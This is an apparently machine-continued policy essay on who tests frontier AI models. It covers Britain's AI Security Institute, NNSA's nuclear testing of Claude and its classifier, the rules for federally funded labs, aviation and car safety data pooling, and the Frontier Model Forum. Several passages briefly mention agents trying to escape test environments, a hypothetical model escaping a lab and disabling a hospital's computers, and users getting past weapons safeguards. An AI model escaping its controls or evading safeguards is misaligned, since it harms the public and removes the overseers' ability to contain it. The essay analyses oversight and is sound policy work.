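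Many of the AI Security Institute's staff know the companies well, and the institute advertises that its team includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who understand frontier models but have never worked for a developer would be hard to find, and former employees may be the best at spotting what a company has left out. Staff who hope to join a company later are probably a greater worry, since the companies pay more and a tester might hesitate to embarrass a future employer.

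The change of name in February 2025 also raised doubts. The government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It announced this alongside the Anthropic memorandum, which made the new name look like part of a friendlier policy toward industry. But the research changed less than the name did. In May, techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association, described an agenda that still covered human control of AI, social disruption and the manipulation of opinion. The institute has since published studies of political persuasion, chatbots that flatter their users and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI.

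Its staff can still give the government bad news. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute wrote to Burnham on November 29, 2026, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham's office published the letter the next day. The warning suited Burnham, who was calling for an international agreement on AI. A better test of the institute's freedom would be a report that Claude was unsafe for the public services that had agreed to try it.

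### Publishing alongside secret work

The British institute tests some of the same models as CAISSI and shares the fears of misuse that reportedly led American officials to stop CAISSI's public reports. It has continued to publish by choosing what to release. Its posts on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, for example, report how far each model got in a simulated attack, which doesn't teach anyone to carry out a real one.

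There is no public evidence that an attacker has benefited from these reports, although such a benefit would be hard to detect. The institute's worst known security failure came from running a test with too much internet access, and publishing the details gave other testers a chance to avoid the mistake. The White House held back models in September, reportedly because of the order in which governments would see them, not because of the institute's publications.

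The US center put its name to one of the institute's reports in July 2026, about six weeks into its own reported pause. The joint report found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. American officials were evidently willing to see a cyber evaluation published when the result was good for American companies.

The British example is less helpful for the most secret work. The institute publishes its hacking results but withholds its biological ones, so it hasn't shown that both could safely be public. Britain also has fewer leading AI companies to protect, so its officials have less reason to confuse embarrassment to the industry with danger to the country.

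## National laboratories testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge

A 1954 law makes many of the important facts about nuclear weapons secret, so Americans who test models for this knowledge have much less choice than Britain's institute in deciding which results are too dangerous to publish. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads and tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. NNSA and the department's laboratories then helped Anthropic build a tool that flags dangerous nuclear conversations. Anthropic has published accuracy figures for the tool but no results from the tests of Claude.

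### Why a company can't write the full test

Restricted Data is a category of secrets that Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept when it rewrote the Act in 1954. It includes all data on how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, and on producing the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them, except what the government has declassified. Restricted Data is "born secret," meaning the Act covers it from the moment someone works it out, even someone with no connection to the government, whereas most military secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Anyone who passes it on with reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years.

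It is unclear how far the government could enforce this against private people. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional. An AI company that relied on winning a similar case would be taking a large risk.

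A company can still test its model on nuclear physics, since the basic principles of a bomb are public and anyone can write questions from a textbook. But a model that can answer only those questions isn't much more dangerous than the textbook. A full test would include questions about the problems that stall weapons programs, and many of those problems and their solutions are secret.

Marking the answers is just as hard. The company's engineers wouldn't know whether an answer was right, and a government weapons scientist might know but couldn't tell them, because confirming a correct guess gives away the secret. Even a score broken down by topic could show which of the model's answers were right. The model also has to run on computers approved for the secrets in the questions, and most of the company's staff couldn't read the records of those sessions.

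### The tests of Claude

NNSA began by testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot program also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run through February 2025.

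Those models are now obsolete, but the partnership has continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates it to February 2024 and says the company relies on NNSA for nuclear and radiological testing and runs no such tests itself. NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance," and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

The same document shows how much more a company can publish about biology. It reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 48% on a hard virology exam, compared with 22% for human experts, and gives the threshold Anthropic set, so readers can disagree with Anthropic's interpretation. Anthropic also concluded that the model could not substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program, and its definition of that danger included nuclear weapons. The document has only one paragraph on the nuclear part of that conclusion and gives no score.

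Anthropic has since changed its policy. The weapons thresholds in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview cover only chemical and biological weapons, so it is less clear what the company would have to do if NNSA reported a bad nuclear result.

### How they built the classifier

After about a year of testing Claude, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was for a classifier, which sorts text into categories as a spam filter does with email. NNSA wrote it at a low enough security classification for Anthropic's staff to use. This solved the legal problem but may have weakened the classifier, which could miss a conversation that is dangerous for a reason that is still secret.

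Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that runs during conversations. Testing it required sample conversations that both sides could see, but NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

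Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the mix of prompts in the test. The classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, so its 3.8% overall error rate came entirely from missing 5.2% of the concerning ones. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 shows that concerning prompts made up about 73% of the set. Out of 300 prompts, that would be around 220 concerning ones and only about 80 harmless ones, with the classifier missing 11 or 12 of the concerning prompts.

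Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system wouldn't flag legitimate discussions, but 80 harmless conversations are too few to support that claim. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have almost a one-in-ten chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

False alarms matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones. A classifier that catches nine or ten of the dangerous conversations but has a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its warnings would be wrong. It could still be very useful, because people would have to review about 1,010 conversations instead of 100,010.

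The test also wasn't independent of the tool's design. NNSA supplied both the warning signs and the examples behind the test prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it held back any prompts for the final test. If it adjusted the classifier and then tested it again on the same prompts, the reported detection rate is probably too high.

### What happened in live use

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, and had already begun using it on a limited amount of Claude traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). When events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news, a kind of false alarm that had not appeared in the test. Anthropic caught these mistakes by summarizing several flagged conversations together in a second step, which gave enough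 context to show they were harmless.

The classifier also caught some deliberate attempts to get dangerous answers from Claude, made by Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But red-teamers are probably easier to spot than a careful weapons engineer who spreads innocent-looking questions over several months and accounts.

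Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rate for live use. It could estimate false alarms by reviewing the conversations the classifier flags. The detection rate is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's consortium, and called it a blueprint they could follow with NNSA. Anthropic did not name any company in its announcement that had agreed to do so, and it is unclear whether any has. Another developer would have to fit a classifier to its own system and would need time from NNSA's experts to check the results. A developer of open models would gain much less, because people who download a model can run it without the classifier.

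### Los Alamos and OpenAI

One of OpenAI's joint tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, was about biology. In 2024 Los Alamos announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help experts carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory procedures, using safe substitutes for dangerous materials. Earlier experiments had measured written work and given the model only text. The new one would also test images and speech, so that someone at the bench could show the model a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong.

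Later work has mostly involved using the models. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer it would share with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It also mentioned earlier projects with OpenAI on AI safety and on the reasoning abilities of the o1 model. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that by August 2025 Venado was on a classified network and running OpenAI's o3 for national security research.

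Using a model on classified problems isn't the same as testing it for danger, because a physicist who asks o3 to analyze an experiment wants a helpful answer and has little reason to find out what a terrorist could do with it. Still, this work gives the laboratories cleared staff who know the models well and computers on which those staff can lawfully use the models with classified information. NNSA has continued to add such computers. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon, that it described as the first with enterprise-wide approval to process secret Restricted Data. NNSA mentioned design work, simulation and AI for scientific research as uses, but not the testing of commercial models.

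### The rules for laboratories that contractors run

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are all federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The government owns them, but contractors run them. A company formed by two university systems and the nonprofit Battelle operates Los Alamos, and a subsidiary of Honeywell operates Sandia.

Under section 35.017 of the federal contracting rules, an agency may create an FFRDC to meet a special long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The agency and the operator sign a sponsoring agreement that states the center's purpose, arranges for its property and debts if the relationship ends, and specifies whether it may work for anyone else. At the Energy Department, the operating contract serves as this agreement and repeats the main duties, so those duties bind the weapons laboratories even as agencies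 revise the general rule.

An FFRDC gets unusual access to government employees, facilities and data, including other companies' confidential data. This access makes a weapons laboratory useful for testing AI, because the same people can lawfully see both warhead designs and a developer's unreleased model. In return, the center must act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence," avoid organizational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. For example, a laboratory would have a serious conflict in testing Claude if its operator also sold a competing AI model.

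The center also may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. The sponsoring agreement must forbid it from bidding against them for federal work, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. This rule hardly matters for nuclear tests, because private evaluators can't offer the same service, but it could matter for biology or hacking, where private firms already test models and might reasonably object if a government-funded laboratory took their customers.

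A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the agency must review the center before renewing the agreement. The agency, which depends on the center's work, assesses whether it still needs the center, whether anyone else could do the work, how well and how economically the center has performed, and whether the center has stayed objective and independent.

### Contracts, ownership and liability

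The Federation of American Scientists argues that FFRDCs don't rely on money from the developers they would assess, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. The weapons laboratories get most of their money from the government, but the Energy Department also lets companies pay them for research, commonly in one of two ways.

In a CRADA, the kind of contract the NIST consortium uses, the company and the laboratory do research together. In a strategic partnership project, the laboratory does the work for the company, which pays the full cost, normally in advance. The department has to approve each project and checks that the work fits the laboratory's mission, won't interfere with government programs and won't put the laboratory in direct competition with American firms.

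A company that pays the full cost can usually own the resulting inventions and keep the data confidential. These terms are reasonable for a manufacturer testing a new alloy, but they could let the developer of a dangerous AI model pay for a test and keep a bad score private. A CRADA usually gives the laboratory more rights in the results, but commercially sensitive results can still stay confidential for years.

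Neither contract gives the company control over Restricted Data. The government controls it regardless of who discovered it or paid for the work, and the Atomic Energy Act doesn't allow patents on inventions useful only in nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls its arrangement with NNSA a formal partnership, but when it announced the classifier, it didn't specify the type of contract, who pays or who owns the tool. Presumably Anthropic owns the software and NNSA keeps its secret tests.

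Unlike at NIST, most people in the laboratory work for a contractor, so someone they harm generally has to sue the contractor instead of the government. But the contractor rarely bears the full cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Energy Department indemnifies its contractors for nuclear accidents, up to a limit of more than $10 billion, even if they were negligent. For most other lawsuits, the operating contract requires the department to repay what insurance doesn't cover, unless the contractor's managers acted in bad faith or failed to use prudent business judgment.

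If a model escaped during a test at Los Alamos and disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the operator, and taxpayers would probably pay most of the cost. The developer wouldn't get the same protection. Under the department's standard terms for company-paid work, the company agrees to cover claims against the government and the laboratory, except those that result directly from the government's or the laboratory's own fault or negligence.

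It would be much harder to settle who pays if a laboratory found nothing alarming in a model that later helped someone build a bomb. Victims could argue that the explosion was a nuclear incident connected to the laboratory's contract, so the Price-Anderson Act's indemnity applied. Congress passed the Act with accidents involving reactors and nuclear materials in mind, so nobody can be sure that a court would agree.

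### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its models also reached NNSA. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

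A judge sided with Anthropic on August 27, and a week later Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) described signs of improving relations. The Pentagon kept its blacklist, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). It is unclear whether NNSA kept testing Claude during the dispute, which was over military contracts and had nothing to do with the tests. If NNSA stopped, nobody may have been testing Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge, since Anthropic had left that work to the agency.

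The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, offers a way around this problem. It directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, including that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. But agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements." The Energy Department could therefore stop buying a company's products and still test its models.

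The memorandum also gave the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include joint red-team exercises and security research that companies can't do alone. The Congressional Research Service lists joint testing among the possible activities. Their stated purpose, however, is to protect American AI from threats such as illicit copying, so an agency could meet the deadline without testing any model's knowledge of weapons. It is unclear whether any joint tests of models' nuclear weapons knowledge have followed, and the memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce them.

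### Whether outsiders should believe the result

Some critics doubt there was much to test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater." She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot.

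This is a fair objection to the announcement, which offers no evidence that Claude knew anything dangerous. But people can also work out secrets from public information. In the 1960s Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified sources, and within about three years they had a design the laboratory considered credible. Current AI models are far better at physics than the ones NNSA first tested, so it isn't safe to assume they can't do something similar. But the physicists' success also supports part of Khlaaf's case, because it suggests that secret design knowledge was never the main obstacle. A bomb builder still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply.

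Only people with clearances can test how much classified information a model knows, and outsiders cannot check their work. The company whose product was being tested announced the classifier's accuracy, based on prompts it had generated itself. NNSA's involvement makes the figures more believable, since the agency could have objected if they were false. But NNSA had also helped build the classifier, so it had some reason to want the project to look successful.

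The laboratories are also the companies' customers. Anthropic described Livermore's expanded use of Claude as one of the largest deployments of its business product in the Energy Department's laboratories, and Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its supercomputer. A finding that Claude was dangerous would be inconvenient for a laboratory that had built its research around it. Still, buying a product doesn't by itself disqualify a laboratory from testing it, and people who know a model well may test it better.

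Defenders of the arrangement can argue, mostly correctly, that it is the only lawful way to test a model against real weapons secrets. The Energy Department could clear a private evaluator instead, but that evaluator would be bound by the same secrecy rules and couldn't tell the public any more than NNSA can. Without some arrangement of this kind, developers would have to guess what such tests would show.

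The Atomic Energy Act protects facts about weapons, but it doesn't require NNSA to keep secret which models it tested, for how long, or whether the safeguards were off. The agency could publish its own statement instead of leaving the announcement to the company, and it could have a second laboratory repeat the test. Los Alamos and Livermore have reviewed each other's warhead work for decades, so their scientists are used to looking for a rival's mistakes without making secrets public.

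## Safety data from competing airlines and carmakers

American airlines and carmakers keep detailed records of what goes wrong with their planes and cars, and have good reasons not to show these to competitors, regulators or plaintiffs' lawyers. Through two government-funded programs, they give some of the records to the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs. MITRE pools the data and reports on each industry as a whole without naming companies. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) began in 2007 with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), an adaptation of the idea for cars, began in 2018 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

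### How ASIAS handles the data

Airlines mainly contribute data from aircraft recorders, which show how each plane flew, and written reports in which pilots and other staff describe safety problems, including their own mistakes. By January 2013, ASIAS had over 136,000 of these reports, along with recorder data from more than 9 million flights, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

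Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company from their data before sending it. MITRE then combines the data with radar tracks, weather records and public databases. In 2015 the members agreed to let MITRE do this for individual flights, so an analyst reading a pilot's account of a close call can also see where both planes were.

Each airline still owns its data, and no other member can view them directly, according to ASIAS's *About* page. An airline can log in and compare its own record with the industry average. MITRE must therefore be able to tell which airline's data are which, even without the names, so the anonymity depends on MITRE keeping its promises.

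The FAA pays for ASIAS but doesn't choose the studies alone. At the time of the 2013 audit, a board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labor unions approved every analysis. The board sent the findings to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government-industry group that decides how to address hazards. Since 2024 ASIAS has been part of a larger body, the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which is responsible for protecting the data and checking that each analysis is sound.

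Seven airlines signed up at the start. ASIAS now counts 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and on-demand operators, and 17 helicopter operators.

### Protection from disclosure and punishment

In 1996 Congress authorized the FAA to keep volunteered safety information confidential. *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), an FAA rule usually called Part 193, sets out how the agency does so. The FAA must first issue an order designating the information as protected. To issue one, it must find, among other things, that the company gave the information voluntarily, that the information concerns safety or security, and that disclosure would discourage others from providing the same kind. The FAA then can't release the information, even under FOIA, except in situations the rule lists. In 2012 Congress added a FOIA exemption that covers the voluntary reports, the recorder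 data and ASIAS's own studies.

Another FAA rule bars the agency from using recorder data from an approved airline program in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Pilots who report their own mistakes through a self-reporting program get similar protection. According to the aviation news service AIN (2009), the inspector general complained that year that poor FAA guidance had left the self-reporting program open to "potential abuse," and told the agency to make clear that it was not an amnesty.

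The protection against lawsuits is weaker. Part 193 restricts the FAA but not the courts, and AviationPros' *More Protection?* warns that a judge could still order the agency to hand over protected data. Lawyers for crash victims can also demand the airline's own copy. MITRE's copy is less useful to them because it doesn't name the airline.

### Two hazards ASIAS found

An early study examined alarms that warn pilots they are too close to the ground. Crews over Northern California had reported more false or overcautious alarms, which are dangerous because pilots may start to ignore real ones. Analysts later used the findings to locate other parts of the country with many such alarms, and CAST adopted three safety measures.

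At Denver, planes approaching two parallel runways were setting off each other's collision alarms. ASIAS analyzed the risk for a joint FAA and industry team, and in 2022 the airport got a new approach path to one of the runways, angled three degrees away from the usual line. This keeps the planes further apart until they are close to landing. ASIAS describes the change as the end of a decade of work on the problem.

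Neither hazard was the fault of one airline. A carrier that looked only at its own flights might have seen a few alarms and blamed its crews, but the pooled data showed that all the airlines were getting them. Pooling works well for problems like these, and leaving out the airlines' names loses little useful information because the fix is a new flight path, whichever airline reported the problem.

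It is harder to say how much safer ASIAS has made flying. CAST reported that the rate of fatal airline accidents had fallen by 83% by 2007, but ASIAS began only that year, so it can't account for the drop. The inspector general's 2013 audit found that only 5 of the 76 safety measures CAST had identified since 2007 came from confidential ASIAS data. The FAA replied that ASIAS had helped it adopt 16 major safety initiatives, but didn't explain the difference between the two figures.

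### What FAA inspectors can't see

FAA airline inspectors have little access to the confidential part of ASIAS. In 2013 the agency had only about 70 accounts with access, mainly for people who ran the program or sat on its boards and working groups. An inspector could join a study involving the airline they inspected, but only under strict nondisclosure rules.

The inspector general thought this wasted useful information. In a survey of inspectors and analysts, 216 of the 292 who knew about ASIAS said that access to national trends would improve their oversight. The figure isn't strong evidence of how much the trends would help, because nearly half of the people surveyed didn't answer and most inspectors would welcome more information. But the audit gives a convincing example of how they could help. If many airlines were having trouble with one type of aircraft, an inspector who could see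 that trend would know what to check at another airline that flew it.

The FAA replied that airlines had never given the data for use in inspections, and that the program depended on their willingness to share. It also noted that inspectors could already see voluntary safety data at the airlines they oversaw. It still agreed to all four of the audit's recommendations, including giving inspectors national trends with the names removed.

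The agency had already promised in 2009 to do this by the end of 2010. When the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) checked again, ASIAS covered 99% of airline operations, but inspectors still had no access to national trends. The FAA again agreed with the recommendations.

The FAA's argument about trust is a good reason to keep one airline's data from its inspector, but not to withhold a national trend, which doesn't identify any airline. A regulator can evidently become so careful about confidentiality that it fails to use information it is allowed to use.

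### The collision over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates crashes, and gave Congress its findings in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

An ASIAS review found 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 through October 2024. ASIAS also had access to data on how close aircraft had come to each other and when cockpit collision alarms had gone off, but wasn't actively monitoring it. The airline, PSA, was a member of ASIAS and reviewed its own pilots' reports, but it didn't have the FAA's radar-based data on close encounters. The Army wasn't a member of ASIAS.

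Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures once it found out. The NTSB blamed the FAA's lack of a process for telling the parties involved, not the anonymity of ASIAS data. Still, the case shows that the company best placed to fix a problem may not know about it unless someone tells it.

Most of the blame shouldn't fall on ASIAS. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, and the FAA didn't act on the proposal. The agency also had data from several other sources that pointed to the danger. Better data sharing doesn't help much if the people who can act on the warnings ignore them.

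The NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA promptly notify those involved in a close call and create a public database of close encounters and their locations. Outsiders could use the database to find a dangerous flight path without learning which pilot or airline had reported it. For shared hazards, this would work better than keeping everything confidential.

### PARTS and automatic braking

Carmakers give PARTS much less data than airlines give ASIAS. They mainly contribute a record of which driver-assistance features each vehicle had when it left the factory. NHTSA supplies police crash reports from 15 states, and Michigan sends its reports directly to MITRE. MITRE links the vehicle records to the crash reports and analyzes the combined data.

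According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the Transportation Department pays the partnership's full cost, but NHTSA has one vote on the governing board, the same as each carmaker. The board acts only if everyone agrees, so NHTSA or any carmaker can block a study.

The first large study, in 2022, covered eight carmakers and about 47 million vehicles. It found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Large-Scale Analysis Using Data from 13 States* (2023). PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covered nine carmakers, 98 million vehicles and more than 21 million police-reported crashes. WardsAuto reported that the reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for model years 2021 to 2023.

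Nobody knew how far each of those cars had been driven, so the researchers compared two kinds of crash instead of simply counting crashes. Automatic braking may stop a car from hitting the one in front, but it shouldn't much affect whether another driver hits the car with automatic braking from behind. The number of times a group of cars is hit from behind therefore gives a rough measure of how much those cars are on the road.

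Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle in front as often as another vehicle hits them from behind. If cars with the feature hit the vehicle in front only 510 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, the estimated reduction is 49%. The researchers also accounted for other differences, such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. The method would exaggerate the benefit if automatic braking made cars stop so suddenly that other drivers hit them more often, but a later check using the cars' mileage supported the method.

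PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a larger reduction, 55.3%, in rear-end crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. Braking systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes involving them by only 8.5%. Lane departure warnings alone had no significant effect on cars running off the road. The researchers knew whether a car had a feature but not whether the driver had switched it on, so the features may work better when switched on than these figures suggest.

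The carmakers sell these features, and any of them could have objected to a study that might make a feature look weak. They allowed the disappointing results to be released, which counts in favor of the partnership's honesty. But the results were bad news about the whole industry, which is easier for a company to accept than bad news about itself alone.

### The price of leaving out the names

PARTS doesn't publish results by carmaker. Each company can privately compare its own vehicles with the average, but a buyer can't find out whose braking system works best. An average reduction of 49% could mean that every company's system is about equally good, or that half the cars have systems that prevent 69% of these crashes and the other half have systems that prevent 29%.

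A company that learns it is below average has a reason to improve, and the newer cars did better. But nobody outside the partnership can tell whether the weakest companies caught up or the best ones pulled further ahead.

Confidentiality also doesn't persuade everyone to join. PARTS has 11 carmakers but not Tesla, whose driver-assistance systems get the most public attention. A promise of no punishment doesn't guarantee candor either. The NTSB found that pilots in the Army brigade involved in the Potomac collision generally felt free to raise safety concerns, yet had filed no operational hazard reports in the year before the collision.

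I still think trading confidentiality for information is worthwhile with airlines and carmakers, because other parts of the system name companies. The NTSB publishes its findings about individual crashes. The FAA can ground an airline, and NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, and it publishes those reports with the companies' names. The confidential programs add information that regulators probably couldn't compel companies to provide, and the public doesn't have to rely on those programs alone.

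### What AI developers could copy

AI developers could give an FFRDC their records of near misses, such as an agent that tried to escape a test environment or a user who got past the safeguards against weapons questions. The center could remove identifying details, look for patterns and tell each developer how it compared with the others. Congress would probably have to pass protections like those in Part 193 first, because an agency can't promise more secrecy than FOIA allows.

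The small number of developers would make anonymity much harder. Suppose five of them share how often testers get past their safeguards, and the average is 12%. A developer whose own figure is 4% can work out that the other four average 14%. With only two members, each could work out the other's exact figure. Descriptions of incidents would reveal even more, since only one or two companies may have a model that could have caused the incident. PARTS shows that a group of nine can work, but it studies how well a type of feature performs across many car models. AI developers could similarly study whether a type of safeguard works, which would be easier to keep anonymous than a study of whose model is most dangerous.

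Speed is another difficulty. PARTS took four years to produce its first large study of crashes, and its November 2025 study covered crashes only up to 2023. Drivers keep cars for many years, so those results are still useful. An AI study that took that long would mostly describe models nobody uses anymore. An AI center would have to publish within weeks, so it would need to collect data in an agreed format from the start.

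Crash data would be the hardest part of PARTS to copy for AI. Police write the crash reports, so a carmaker can't improve its results by leaving some out. AI developers hold most of the records of how people misuse their models, and they decide what counts as misuse. Companies with better monitoring would also find more incidents and look worse. AI misuse has no obvious equivalent of the rear-end crash that the PARTS researchers use for comparison.

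AI developers could still count some events. The NTSB found that even aviation had no standard definition of when two aircraft are too close, and ASIAS had been running for more than 17 years by the time of the collision. Developers could start with a narrow event that is fairly easy to recognize, such as an agent taking unauthorized action against a real computer system during a test. Britain's AI Security Institute published such a count after its July 2026 incident. Developers could report the number of runs and incidents, and an outside auditor could check a sample of their logs.

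Pooled figures would help AI developers learn from each other's mistakes, but a government couldn't use them to judge whether a particular model is safe to release, because the figures wouldn't identify the model. American airlines share their data anonymously, but in an industry where some incidents must be reported and the government investigates every crash. American AI developers would start sharing data anonymously without mandatory reporting or government investigations already in place.

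## The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry consortium through which leading AI developers already share some confidential safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. It publishes guidance on testing frontier models, funds outside research and runs a private channel for members to warn each other about weaknesses and threats. Companies control it entirely, whereas the government leads NIST's consortium. The Forum's members must take care that their cooperation on safety doesn't break antitrust law.

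### Members, money and control

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's news listing. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board representative from each of the six companies but none from xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a good safety record and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer a few months behind the leaders could therefore qualify. Some Chinese developers probably meet the frontier-model requirement, but none had a seat on the board.

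The Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Unlike charities, these organizations exist to serve their members' common interests. They may lobby, though the Forum says it doesn't.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of CAISSI's budget and about 4% of the British institute's. The annual report doesn't include the number of staff, but $3 million would probably pay for about a dozen people. The executive director is Chris Meserole.

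Four of the six board members had "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles at their companies. The board had no seat for a government, an independent scientist or anyone representing the public.

### What members tell each other

All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

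- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak that works or a way to corrupt the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. A member might describe a group of hackers and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

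A warning about a capability is probably the hardest to share. If Google told Anthropic that one of its unreleased models could guide a novice through making a virus, Google would also be telling a competitor how good the model was.

The companies that signed the agreement receive the information, and sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety methods, and had used them to make their models safer. It doesn't say how many warnings they exchanged or describe a flaw that anyone fixed as a result. Its examples of what members had shared don't include any dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't get the missing details through a FOIA request because the Forum is a private body.

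The founders also tasked the Forum with sharing information with governments, but it has done less of this. In the February update, it planned to extend sharing to other frontier developers first and to build channels to governments "as needed." In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) explained that a developer may choose to tell an agency about a new capability or early red-team results, informally and on terms both sides accept. What the government learns this way therefore depends mostly on each company. Information can also reach the government through government-linked sharing centers.

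If a member ignores a warning, a victim's lawyers could also use that warning against it in court, just as they could use a critical government test report. The Forum says its system keeps exchanges confidential, but a private contract can't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents.

### Cooperation against copying

The best-known use of the channel is against companies that copy models. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation." In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The American companies' terms of service forbid Chinese competitors from doing this.

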